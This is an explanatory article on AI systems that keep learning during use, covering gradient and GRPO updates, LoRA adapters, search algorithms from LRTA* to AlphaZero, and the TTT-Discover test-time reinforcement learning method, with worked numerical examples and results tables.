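# AI systems that keep learning while they are used, and the fading line between training and inference

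## Training, inference and what can change in a running model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers usually train it, stop training, test the result, and then serve the same model to everyone until the next version is ready. Some systems instead keep learning while people use them. They may adjust the network for one problem and then discard the adjustment, write lessons into files that the model reads later, or retrain at intervals on what users do. Researchers call the general subject continual learning, which means learning from a sequence of experiences while keeping earlier abilities. The subject is older than language models, and its vocabulary is unsettled, partly because people use "learning" both for a network whose numbers have changed and for one that has just read something useful.

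### How a model learns

Those numbers are the model's weights, often billions of them, and they determine how the network turns an input into an output. Training means changing the weights so that the model does better on some measured objective. The basic operation is the gradient step. A program computes the loss, a number for how badly the model did on a batch of examples, and works out for every weight how the loss would respond if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss:

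new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

The factor η, the learning rate, is small, so a single step changes little.

Pre-training repeats this step over an enormous body of text. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually followed, so the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.6 for 0.01.

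In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task instead of from text to imitate. It makes several complete attempts, called rollouts, and a test or a judge gives each one a reward. The update then makes the choices in the better attempts more probable. In the simplest form of GRPO, a widely used method, an attempt is better if its reward is above the group's average. If 4 of 16 attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the average, so the rewards provide no basis for an update. Researchers call the model a policy in this setting, meaning a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation.

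Instead of updating every weight, developers can train an adapter, a small set of new weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. The most common kind, LoRA, adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, so the layer computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, an adapter of rank 32 (the shorter dimension of B and A) has 262,144 weights, one sixty-fourth of the 16.8 million in W. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

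Inference is running the model to produce an output. The weights stay fixed, but the context varies. The context is the instructions, conversation and documents available to the model. OpenAI's developer page *Compare models* lists one model with a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, enough for several long books. A frozen model, one whose weights do not change in use, can still get better at a task from its context. Given a few worked examples in an invented notation, it will often handle the next one. This is in-context learning, which *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces to work on large language models in 2020.

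### Train, freeze, test, serve

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a current product that follows the conventional order. Anthropic pre-trained the model on web text, other datasets and text from other models, then put it through post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. The company saved snapshots, called checkpoints, during training and ran most of the reported evaluations on the final ones. The card, published on 1 September 2026, gives June 2026 as the knowledge cut-off, the date after which the training data stops. News from July can reach such a model only through its context, for instance as a search result.

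This order is convenient because the tests are run on the same weights that users later get. But the tests don't cover everything about the product, because even when the weights don't change, behaviour also depends on the text and software around them. Fable and Mythos have the same weights but different safeguards, and Anthropic found that safety instructions in the context on its own website improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

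An agent is a model that runs in a loop and calls tools. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the normal agent as episodic, meaning that it takes a task, returns a result and resets, discarding whatever it found out. A designer can then reason about safety one task at a time, because the agent's past doesn't matter if the current prompt is clean and the current tool calls are authorised. This no longer holds when an agent saves state between tasks. A summary from months ago can outweigh new evidence, and a stored credential can still open an account after the user meant it to expire.

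### Four questions about a changing system

Nearly any system that learns in use can be classified by what changes, how long the change lasts, who shares it, and what signal drives it. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an overlapping scheme that sorts methods by feedback signal, the thing updated, time horizon and objective. They don't include sharing, but Ding and colleagues do, as "scope", one of six properties they ask about for any piece of stored state.

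A running system may change its context, a store of notes, a set of fast weights (a small part of the network that the system rewrites while it reads a sequence), an adapter, or all its weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares these options by how hard they are to update and how well they retain information. Weights are the hardest to update but give the most stable recall. Context is the quickest to use but the least durable, because it has a hard length limit and attention weakens over long texts. External notes are easy to write and a person can read them, but the system has to find the right note each time. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), a coding agent revises written skills after each batch of feedback while its model stays frozen, and a large part of the difficulty is deciding which tasks should use which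 skill.

In one experiment, an LLM agent got most of its improvement without any change to its weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran a 9-billion-weight model through 109 tasks in four environments, among them a code repository and a database. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored these before the agent could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. With no adaptation, the mean success rate was 28.8%. Replaying past attempts in the context, with frozen weights, raised it to 49.4%, and training an adapter with GRPO as well brought a modest further gain, to 51.6%. With past attempts in its context, the agent looked fewer things up, but it also often skipped inspecting and checking the current task. Adding GRPO restored much of the checking. The study used one fairly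 small model on short streams of 21 to 44 tasks, so the ratio between the two gains may not carry over to larger systems.

How long a change lasts is a separate choice from the technique used to make it. Niu and colleagues distinguish the evidence behind an update from how long the update lasts. A system can change after a single observation and keep the result permanently, or gather a long record and then reset. Changes to weights can likewise be kept or reset. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tests In-place TTT, a fast-weight method that resets between inputs, whereas Mirtaheri and colleagues kept their adapter, and the running averages that guide its training, throughout a stream of tasks.

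How far an error spreads depends on how widely the component containing it is shared. A wrong note in one person's assistant harms only that person, but if the note were in a shared library, it would reach every agent that loads it. An adapter for a single customer leaves the base model unchanged for other customers.

The learning signal may be the text itself (how well the model predicted the next token), the model's own confidence, agreement among its answers, an automatic verifier such as a test suite, or users' reactions. Signals from inside the model are easy to obtain, but Niu and colleagues warn that they can reinforce confident mistakes. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) gives an example. A game-playing agent wrote its findings into a database, and a second language-model call judged when it had learned enough about a topic to move on. The agent completed its whole curriculum in about 32 actions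 but solved no levels. It had misread the changes on the screen, built a consistent but false account of the rules, and received high marks for it. The weights were frozen throughout, so the fault lay entirely in the notes and the signal used to approve them.

The table applies the four questions to five typical systems. The frozen chatbot is the conventional pre-trained model, and the last four rows show how the others differ from it.

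| | Frozen chatbot | Chatbot with saved notes | Model trained on a single problem | Fast-weight model | Product retrained on user behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Context | Stored text that re-enters the context | Usually an adapter | A small set of weights inside the network | An adapter or all weights |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | Until someone edits or deletes it | Usually one problem | Usually one sequence | Permanently, through successive versions |
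| Who shares it | One user | One user or a team | Whoever set the problem | One user | Everyone |
| What drives it | The text in the conversation | Task feedback, user requests, the model's own summaries | Rewards for the model's attempts | Errors in predicting the incoming text | Users' choices, ratings and corrections |
| Knowledge cut-off | Fixed | Fixed in the weights; notes can be newer | Fixed, apart from what the attempts reveal | Fixed, plus the current sequence | Moves with each update |
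| Reproducibility | Needs the weights, context and sampling settings | Also needs the notes as they stood | Needs the changed weights or a full record of the run | Needs everything the model read since the last reset | Needs the checkpoint live at that moment |
| Serving cost | Baseline | Extra retrieval and longer context | High: many attempts and gradient steps | Extra computation as text arrives | Near baseline per request, plus repeated training and testing |
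| Undoing a change | Close the conversation | Delete the note, then trace its effects | Discard the adapter | Reset the fast weights | Restore an old checkpoint for everyone |

Even the frozen models in the first column do not always reproduce an output. Chatbots normally pick each token partly at random, and small rounding differences between machines can change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. But an investigator can still rerun the same frozen model. With the other systems, that is possible only if someone saved the right state at the right time.

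Notes add to the price of every call in which the model reads them. At the $8 per million input tokens that OpenAI lists for the model mentioned above, 50,000 tokens of notes add 40 cents to a call, or 2 cents if the service has the text cached at the listed discount. Gradient steps need extra memory, because the machine has to hold intermediate results from the whole network to compute the gradients. For one image-recognition model, Niu and colleagues cite 832 megabytes for plain inference and 5,165 megabytes for Tent, a method that updates only a few of the weights. Frozen weights also let one copy of the model answer many users at once, while personal weights require the server to track which weights belong to which user.

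A change stored as readable text is not always the easiest to undo. Ding and colleagues point out that a deleted record can survive in a summary made from it, and that an agent may already have acted on the record by sending a message or starting a purchase. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, rank a corrupted skill in a shared library as worse than a bad weight update, because developers can roll back the weights while the skill keeps spreading. But developers can roll back the weights only if someone kept the earlier checkpoint and noticed the damage. The ranking also compares a shared library with a contained update, whereas a bad update to a model that everyone uses spreads at once. Recovery seems to depend more on how widely a change is shared and what records are kept than on whether the change is stored in text or in weights.

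### A continuum of timescales

Surveys from 2026 increasingly treat training and inference as parts of one continuum. Chen and colleagues, who reviewed 1,250 papers, describe "a continuum of update timescales" and order the changes a deployed system can make by how long they last. A revised answer lasts only for the episode, a weight update made during use lasts for a session, and changes to the surrounding software and its stored skills accumulate indefinitely. Hou and colleagues reach a similar view by starting from the older literature on continual learning, which assumed that learning happens before deployment, in the weights, and by gradient steps on data that comes from outside or was collected earlier. They instead treat when, where and how a system learns as open questions. *Continual Learning Exam* likewise defines continual learning in agents to include lasting updates to the software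 around the model on equal terms with updates to the weights.

The surveys agree less about borderline cases. A running model always changes as it reads, because it caches intermediate results for each token to avoid computing them again. Niu and colleagues don't count this cache as learning, because it is part of the standard procedure and no feedback shapes it. They do count fast weights, which also change with each token, because each change is a step towards a better score on some objective. They exclude systems that log what happens in use and improve only after a separate round of offline training. That rule is easy to apply to a yearly release but harder to apply to a product whose training pipeline runs every few hours.

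None of this removes the distinction between training and inference. Search, in which a model generates many candidate answers and picks one, can improve an answer but usually leaves the system unchanged afterward, as Hou and colleagues note. The same is true of in-context learning. A user can spend an hour teaching a frozen model the conventions of a private filing system, and by the end it may apply them without error. But its weights are still identical to those the developer tested, and the next conversation starts with no trace of the lesson unless some software has saved this one.

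## How search improves a model's choices, and when the improvement is kept

Search means trying out possible actions, usually in simulation, before choosing one. A chess program, for example, plays through thousands of continuations before it moves. Many search procedures estimate how good each option is and correct those estimates as results come in. Much of reinforcement learning works the same way, and the two differ mainly in how long the corrected estimates last.

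### Correcting estimates along the way

In 1990 the computer scientist Richard Korf published learning real-time A* (LRTA*), a method for an agent that has to start moving before it has found a complete route to its goal. The agent stores an estimate of the distance from each place to the goal. At every step, it adds the distance to each neighbouring place to that place's estimate and moves to the neighbour with the lowest total. It also records that total as the new estimate for the place it is leaving.

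Suppose an agent stands at a junction three steps from an exit and has an estimate of how many steps remain from each neighbouring position. One neighbour is a dead end just behind the exit's wall, so its estimate is a misleading 1. The other is the corridor to the exit, with a correct estimate of 2. Adding the one step needed to reach each neighbour gives totals of 2 and 3, so the agent walks into the dead end and records 2 for the junction. The only way on is back, at a total of 1 + 2 = 3, so the agent raises the dead end's estimate to 3. At the junction the totals are now 4 and 3, so the agent takes the corridor and gets out after five steps in all. On a second trip from the junction, it uses the stored estimates, goes straight down the corridor and needs only three steps.

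*Achieving Goals Quickly Using Real-time Search* explains that when the agent returns to a state, it uses the learned estimate instead of repeating the search. A later variant, LSS-LRTA*, looks further ahead and corrects the estimate of every state it has expanded, not just the current one. Learning can still be slow, because an agent may move back and forth between the same few states many times while their estimates gradually rise. The learned estimates also apply to only one map and one goal.

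### A permanent memory and a temporary one

In the board game Go, exact positions rarely recur from one game to the next, so a table with one entry per position is of little use later. Silver, Sutton and Müller (2008), in *Sample-Based Learning and Search with Permanent and Transient Memories*, got round this with a design called Dyna-2, which judges a position by features that many positions share. Their features were small patterns of stones, up to 3 by 3, at each location on a 9-by-9 board. There are nearly a million of these, and about 200 are present at any moment. Each pattern has a weight in a permanent memory and another in a transient memory, and the program adds them up:

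value = sum of permanent weights + sum of transient weights (over the patterns present)

In the Go program, a further function squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1.

The program updates its permanent weights from real experience and its transient weights during search. Before each move, it plays simulated games against itself from the current position, almost 2,000 a second. After each simulated move, it compares its new value estimate with the one from a move earlier and adjusts the transient weights according to the difference, called the temporal-difference error. The permanent weights follow the same learning rule, so the search is itself reinforcement learning on simulated games. The program resets the transient weights to zero when a new game begins.

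Erasing the transient memory keeps a correction for one position from carrying over to others. Go players normally consider a shape called the empty triangle bad, and the permanent memory can learn that. In some positions the shape is good, and simulated games from such a position raise its weight in the transient memory to compensate. If the program wrote that correction into permanent memory, it would presumably play worse in the many positions where the shape is bad.

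The researchers trained the permanent memory on 100,000 games of self-play and tested the program against GnuGo, a standard opponent. With the permanent memory alone, the program won 5% of games. With the transient memory alone, it slightly outperformed UCT, the basis of the best 9-by-9 Go programs at the time, and with both memories it outperformed UCT by a clear margin. The permanent knowledge was too crude for good play on its own, but it gave the search a better starting point.

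### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

UCT is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures and searches mainly the promising branches. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version used in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero. This version uses a neural network that outputs a prior probability for each legal move and a value, which estimates how likely the current player is to win. Each simulation has three steps.

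1. **Select.** Start from the current position and go down the tree, choosing at each point the move with the highest score under the rule below.
2. **Expand.** On reaching a position that is not yet in the tree, add it and run the network once to get its priors and value.
3. **Back up.** Return along the path, add one to the visit count of each move on it, and set that move's Q to the average of all values found beneath it.

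In training, the program runs 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds and then picks a move according to the visit counts. In its strongest setting it simply plays the most visited move. The selection rule is a variant of one called PUCT:

score = Q + c × prior × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is higher for moves that have done well. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network assigns a high probability and which the search has rarely tried. The constant c sets the size of the bonus.

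Suppose a position has three moves with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Their values are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which the search learns only by trying them. In this example, c is 1, untried moves have a Q of 0, and ties go to the move with the higher prior. The first three simulations all go to the first move, and the fourth goes to the second. The third move, which is the best, gets its first visit only in the 34th simulation, when the total number of visits has made its bonus large enough. It then outscores the others and gets the next 66 simulations as well. After 100 simulations, the visit counts are 9, 24 and 67.

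The search doesn't change the network's weights. The new knowledge is in the tree, and AlphaGo Zero keeps only the branch below the move played for the next search and discards the rest. Silver, Sutton and Müller had already shown that plain Monte Carlo tree search is a special case of Dyna-2, with no permanent memory, one table entry per position, and updates that average the results.

This temporary knowledge can greatly improve a model's choices. AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it played its most probable move without looking ahead, and 5,185 when it searched for five seconds per move. On the Elo scale, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

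### What the visit counts amount to

DeepMind's engineers designed the selection rule by hand. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem already familiar from reinforcement learning, which is to find the policy y that maximises

expected value under y − λ × KL(prior, y)

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the second term penalizes distance from the network's prior. PUCT always selects the move for which one more visit would raise this quantity fastest. As the number of simulations N grows, λ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, so the result depends less on the prior and more on the values the search has found.

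Swapping the two policies in the KL term gives a related problem with a simpler solution, in which each move's new probability is proportional to its old probability × exp(value/λ). With λ = 0.25, the new probabilities of the three moves are as follows.

| Move | Old probability | Value | Old probability × exp(value/0.25) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.34 | 0.22 |
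| Second | 0.3 | 0.5 | 2.22 | 0.37 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.45 | 0.41 |

The expected value of playing from this position rises from 0.35 to 0.56. At the same λ, the penalty that matches AlphaZero's search gives probabilities of 0.23, 0.22 and 0.55, with an expected value of 0.60. Both rules shift probability towards better moves while still taking the prior into account.

Visit counts lag behind the exact solution. In the 100-simulation example, 67% of the visits went to the third move, but the exact solution at that point already gives it a probability of 0.81. Grill and colleagues tested whether this lag matters by replacing the counts with the exact solution in a scaled-down MuZero, a relative of AlphaZero that searches in a learned model of its environment. On the video game Ms. Pacman, their version did much better than the original with 5 simulations per move but only marginally better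 with 50. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the network's training target.

### Training a network on its own search

In the three-move example, search raised the expected value from 0.35 to 0.56. If the program discards that result, it starts from 0.35 the next time it meets the position and must repeat the whole search to get back to 0.56. If its developers instead train the network to output the improved probabilities, which is called distillation, the program starts from 0.56 without searching. A second search with the same rule and values then produces probabilities of 0.04, 0.21 and 0.76, which raise the expected value to 0.72. This assumes that the network copies the search results perfectly.

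In practice, most of the benefit of keeping the improvement comes in positions that the search never examined. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) points out that search finds strong actions from a single state but learns nothing that generalises to other states. A neural network can generalise across states.

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) turned this into a training method called expert iteration. The "apprentice" is a network that picks moves without looking ahead, and the "expert" is a tree search. The apprentice plays games to generate positions, and the expert searches from each of them. Training then teaches the apprentice to reproduce the expert's output, and the updated apprentice guides the expert's next searches.

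The experiments used Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board. One apprentice network learned to predict only the expert's chosen move, while another learned how the expert's search distributed its visits across the possible moves. The two predicted the expert's moves about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger. Its training penalised it less for confusing two moves of similar strength, and so put more weight on the decisions that mattered.

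After more training, a network of the second kind won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which ran 10,000 simulations per move. When the network was used to guide that search, the guided version won 97% of games against the original. Doubling the number of simulations instead gave a win rate of only 56%. With longer training, later networks using a single pass comfortably outperformed earlier full searches.

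AlphaGo Zero, developed independently, uses the same loop. Its training minimises

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a small penalty on large weights

where z is the actual result of the game, v the network's predicted result, π(a) the probability that the search gave to move a, and p(a) the probability from the network. The first term makes the value estimate match real outcomes and the second makes the network imitate its own search. Starting from random play, the program generated 4.9 million games in about three days and then beat the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. AlphaZero, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, extended the method to chess and shogi and lost none of its 100 games against the chess program Stockfish.

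AlphaZero learns from its searches only during training. In those matches it was already fully trained, and it searched without updating its network. So it follows the conventional order of training before use, even though search is central to both.

### Training the policy for the next few moves

A program can also change its weights during play. In *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, Fickinger, Hu and colleagues (2021) dropped the search tree and instead trained the network at decision time. Their program starts from a stored policy, the blueprint, and simulates many short continuations from the current state. It estimates the value of what would follow the last simulated step, then takes gradient steps that make the better choices more likely. It plays the fine-tuned policy for a few moves, then goes back to the blueprint and starts again.

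Fine-tuning has an advantage over a search tree because what the program learns about one state carries over to similar ones. This matters in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Because of the hidden cards, a conventional search for the best pair of moves by two players would have to consider about 20²⁰ combinations. In a harder variant with only two hint tokens, the blueprint achieved a perfect score in 17.5% of games. The best previous search method, SPARTA, raised this to 26.9%, and fine-tuning raised it to 31.0%, but fine-tuning was slow, taking about 180 seconds per move. In standard Hanabi, where the blueprint was already strong, the two methods performed about equally well.

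Fickinger and colleagues compared two ways to use 800,000 extra game samples on a weak Ms. Pacman policy that scored 1,880. More ordinary training raised the score to 1,920. Using the samples during play, to fine-tune the policy to its current situation, raised it to 5,510. But ordinary training leaves a slightly better policy for every future game, while fine-tuning during play starts the next game from the 1,880 policy and has to repeat all that computation.

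### Search with a language model

The simplest search with a language model is best-of-N sampling. The model produces N independent answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of N succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is 63% for p = 1% and N = 100. But later attempts don't build on earlier ones, and if the same problem comes up tomorrow, each attempt will still have a 1% chance of success. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise a good answer. Without one, a system can return the most common answer instead.

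Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, explain how a search can carry progress from one attempt to the next while the model stays frozen. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example. It keeps a store of past attempts with their scores and works in a cycle:

1. Software picks an earlier solution from the store, usually a high-scoring one but sometimes a weak one, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
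2. It writes a new prompt from the problem description, that solution and information from earlier attempts.
3. The model proposes a revised solution, normally as code.
4. An evaluator runs the code and scores the result, for instance by its speed, and the attempt goes into the store.

Researchers call this evolutionary search because the rules for choosing and combining earlier attempts imitate mutation and crossover. A later attempt can start from a program that is already fast instead of from scratch. But the search doesn't make the model itself more skilled. This is the main criticism from Yuksekgonul and colleagues, whose own method trains the model as it searches.

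Keeping the progress in prompts can also use up the model's context. When the same researchers ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, with 25,600 attempts per problem, its prompts grew so long that the model often ran out of context before it finished its answer. This may partly reflect that model's 32,768-token limit, and the researchers left OpenEvolve's prompts unchanged to stay faithful to the original.

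### Does a later decision start from a better place?

A useful test of whether a search also counts as learning is whether it gives a later decision a better starting point. The answer can depend on which later decision we consider.

| Method | Next decision in the same task | First decision in a new task |
|---|---|---|
| LRTA* | Better, wherever it has corrected the estimates | Better only with the same map and goal |
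| AlphaGo Zero in a match | Better, from the part of the tree it keeps | Unchanged |
| Dyna-2 | Better, from the transient memory | Better only if the permanent memory has also learned |
| Expert iteration and AlphaZero in training | Better, from the tree where the program keeps it | Better once training has updated the network |
| Fine-tuning at decision time | Better until the program returns to the blueprint | Unchanged |
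| Best-of-N | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| AlphaEvolve | Better, from the stored attempts | Unchanged, unless the stored attempts are relevant |

Whether a system's weights change is a poor guide to whether it keeps the improvement from search. Fickinger and colleagues' program runs thousands of gradient steps for a single decision in Hanabi, then discards the updates. LRTA* has no neural network, yet it improves from one trip to the next.

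Lasting change isn't always better, because a correction can be right for one position and wrong in general, as the empty triangle shows. Expert iteration deals with this by training on searches from hundreds of thousands of positions, so the network learns mainly what they have in common. A system that permanently updated its weights after every individual search would lack that protection.

### When the value estimate is wrong

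Everything so far assumes that the value estimates guiding the search are roughly right. If they aren't, search can make decisions worse, because it looks for the option with the highest estimate, which is often too high.

Suppose the third move in the example is worth 0, although the program estimates its value at 0.8. The old probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then have a true expected value of 0.27. The update shifts probability to the bad move, which lowers the true expected value to 0.23 while the program's estimate rises to 0.56. If its developers distil the result and search again with the same faulty value, the true expected value falls to 0.11. Discarding the search result would have limited the damage to one decision.

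Best-of-N has the same weakness. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 1,000, about ten of every eleven accepted answers are wrong. Drawing more samples makes the system more likely to return an answer, but doesn't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. Fickinger and colleagues note that tree search can also waste samples. In the worst case, it goes very deep into a branch it has wrongly rated best and needs more samples than a method that tries all moves equally.

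Search can correct a poor estimate if it reaches real outcomes. In Go, the consequences of a move may appear only after dozens of moves. Silver, Sutton and Müller compared Dyna-2 with a conventional search that looked a few moves ahead and then relied on the permanent memory's estimates. Dyna-2 won far more games because it started from those estimates and revised them by playing simulated games to the end. AlphaZero's training similarly compares each predicted result with the actual one, so an overestimate like the faulty 0.8 in the example should soon fall, once the program has lost enough games from that position.

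The penalty for moving away from the prior also helps at first, because it keeps a few misleading simulations from overturning a confident prior. The penalty shrinks as the search continues, on the assumption that more simulations give better value estimates. But if the error comes from the value network itself, extra simulations may just repeat it.

A third safeguard is to compare the new policy with the old one before using it. In Hanabi, Fickinger and colleagues evaluated both on 10,000 simulated continuations and switched only if the fine-tuned policy was better by a set margin. AlphaGo Zero's developers made each new checkpoint play 400 games against the current best, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them. The test may not always be necessary. AlphaZero's developers dropped it and updated a single network continually, and Anthony and colleagues found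 they could omit it in Hex, where it would have taken too much computation.

In both cases, though, the rules of the game determined the winner, so training kept correcting the values. The Hanabi comparison also relies on an accurate simulator, and a policy that exploits a flaw in the simulator would still pass the comparison. These replies are strongest for games, proofs and programs with a trustworthy test. They are weaker when the score comes from another model, because neither longer search nor a comparison using the same score will reveal that the score is wrong.

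## Training on one problem while solving it

A search that can score attempts reliably can also use the scores to train the model while the model is still working on the problem. This is a form of test-time training, which means updating some of a model's weights during inference, using the problem at hand. It is called test-time reinforcement learning when the model trains on its own attempts, with their scores as rewards. The clearest example is TTT-Discover, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues released in January 2026. It is designed to find one solution better than any known before, so the trained model doesn't need to be useful afterwards.

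### The training loop

TTT-Discover needs a written description of the problem, a program that scores any candidate solution, and a store of past solutions. In one task, the model had to write a GPU kernel, a small program that performs one operation on a graphics chip. The reward was higher for faster kernels and zero for kernels that gave wrong results. Each round has five steps.

1. Software picks a past solution from the store as the starting point for each of eight groups.
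2. The model writes 64 new attempts per group, reasoning first and then producing code.
3. The evaluator runs the code and scores every attempt.
4. The attempts and their scores go into the store.
5. One gradient step changes an adapter so that the better attempts become more likely, and the next round uses the changed model.

AlphaEvolve works in much the same way up to the fourth step, but its model stays frozen. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with a LoRA adapter of rank 32. They ran 25,600 attempts per problem, in 50 rounds of 512. They estimate the price on Tinker, a commercial training service, at about $500 per problem, or roughly two cents an attempt, with an average of 3,000 prompt tokens and 16,000 output tokens per attempt.

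The rule for picking a starting point is a variant of PUCT in which Q is the highest reward reached in one step from a stored solution, instead of the average. Suppose one kernel has led to three new ones with rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another has led to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The second kernel gets the higher Q because its best result is 0.9, even though its average is only 0.4. The average makes sense in Go, because a player who picks a move has to accept whatever follows. Here the program can keep the 0.9 and discard the other two. The rule also gives a higher prior to solutions that rank higher in the store, and it keeps PUCT's usual bonus for rarely tried options, so the program still tries weaker ones sometimes.

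### Why the update favours the best attempt

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the average reward, because developers will use the resulting policy again and again. In a search for one record, a policy that fails almost every time is fine if it succeeds once. TTT-Discover therefore maximises a different quantity, the entropic objective:

J = log (average of exp(β × reward))

The average runs over attempts from the same starting point. When β is close to zero, maximising J is the same as maximising the average reward. As β grows, J/β approaches the highest reward the policy can reach.

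Suppose a model can follow a safe approach that always earns 0.6, or a risky one that earns 0.5 nine times in ten and 1.0 one time in ten. The risky approach has the lower average, 0.55, so ordinary training moves the model away from it. With β = 5, J is 3.00 for the safe approach and 3.25 for the risky one, so entropic training moves the model towards the risky approach.

In the update, each attempt counts in proportion to

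exp(β × reward) / (average of exp(β × reward)) − 1

Here is one group of four attempts with β = 5, next to the simple rule that subtracts the group's mean reward of 0.65.

| Reward | Reward minus mean | Entropic weight minus one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 0.5 | −0.15 | −0.75 |
| 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.58 |
| 1.0 | +0.35 | +2.08 |

The important difference between the rules is in the third row. The simple rule discourages the 0.6 attempt only a third as strongly as the two at 0.5, while the entropic rule discourages it nearly 80% as strongly, because scoring slightly above a poor attempt counts for little when another attempt reached 1.0. The entropic numbers are also larger, but a higher learning rate would have the same effect on the simple rule.

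A fixed β can be too small late in a run, when the attempts may all be good, with rewards of, say, 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01. With β still at 5, the best attempt gets a weight of only +0.04, although that last improvement may have been the hardest to find. A β large enough to give it much more weight would have made training unstable at the start. Yuksekgonul and colleagues therefore set β separately for each starting point, by limiting the KL divergence between the reweighted policy and the current one. A separate KL penalty discourages the adapter from moving too far from the original model.

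### What TTT-Discover found

The researchers reported every problem they tried. For most of these problems, they also drew 25,600 independent samples from the frozen model, so both methods had the same number of attempts.

| Task | Better is | Best earlier result | Frozen model, best of 25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriMul kernel on an H100 chip (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
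| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
| Fishing-net programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Scheduling programming contest | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
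| MLA-Decode kernel, first of three machines (microseconds) | Lower | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

The most striking result is for TriMul, an operation at the core of the protein-structure program AlphaFold. Programmers had already competed to write the fastest kernel for it. The frozen model's best attempt was slower than the fifth-placed human entry, while TTT-Discover's was 15% faster than the winner. The reward used timings from H100 chips only, but the method also beat the best human kernels on three other kinds of chip. On the older A100, its kernel took 2,198 microseconds, compared with 4,532 for the best human one. The competition's organisers wrote that its approach resembled the best human one but was better executed. They also warned that storing intermediate values at lower precision, which the rules allowed, could cause numerical trouble in full workloads.

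Erdős' problem, from 1955, is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two sets of equal size, A and B, so that when every member of B is subtracted from every member of A, the most common difference occurs as few times as possible. For the numbers 1 to 4, the split {1, 4} and {2, 3} gives four different results, so none occurs more than once, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives −2 twice. The quantity of interest is this minimum count divided by n, for very large n. A valid construction proves an upper bound on it, which anyone can check by direct calculation. The best human bound was 0.380927, and AlphaEvolve had lowered it to 0.380924.

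TTT-Discover improved on AlphaEvolve's result by 0.000048, which is 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement on the human record. Plain sampling from frozen gpt-oss-120b also beat AlphaEvolve, by 0.000018. Training can account for at most the remaining five-eighths of TTT-Discover's improvement, because TTT-Discover also reused earlier solutions and plain sampling did not. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, TTT-Discover reached only 0.380932, slightly worse than the human record.

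The 0.380876 bound may no longer be the best. *EvoDuet* (September 2026) logs a search query for the code behind constructions at about 0.38086 to 0.38087, but the query alone doesn't confirm those values. The problem remains a common test for methods of this kind, and *CURIO* (October 2026) also uses it.

TTT-Discover set no record on three tasks. On the second autocorrelation inequality, it fell short of a construction from a later version of AlphaEvolve. In circle packing, where the goal is to fit a given number of circles into a square so that their total radius is as large as possible, it only matched the best known results for 26 and 32 circles. The MLA-Decode kernel had to run on AMD chips, but the researchers could not rent enough of them and trained with timings from a different chip. None of the resulting kernels was significantly faster than the best human-written one.

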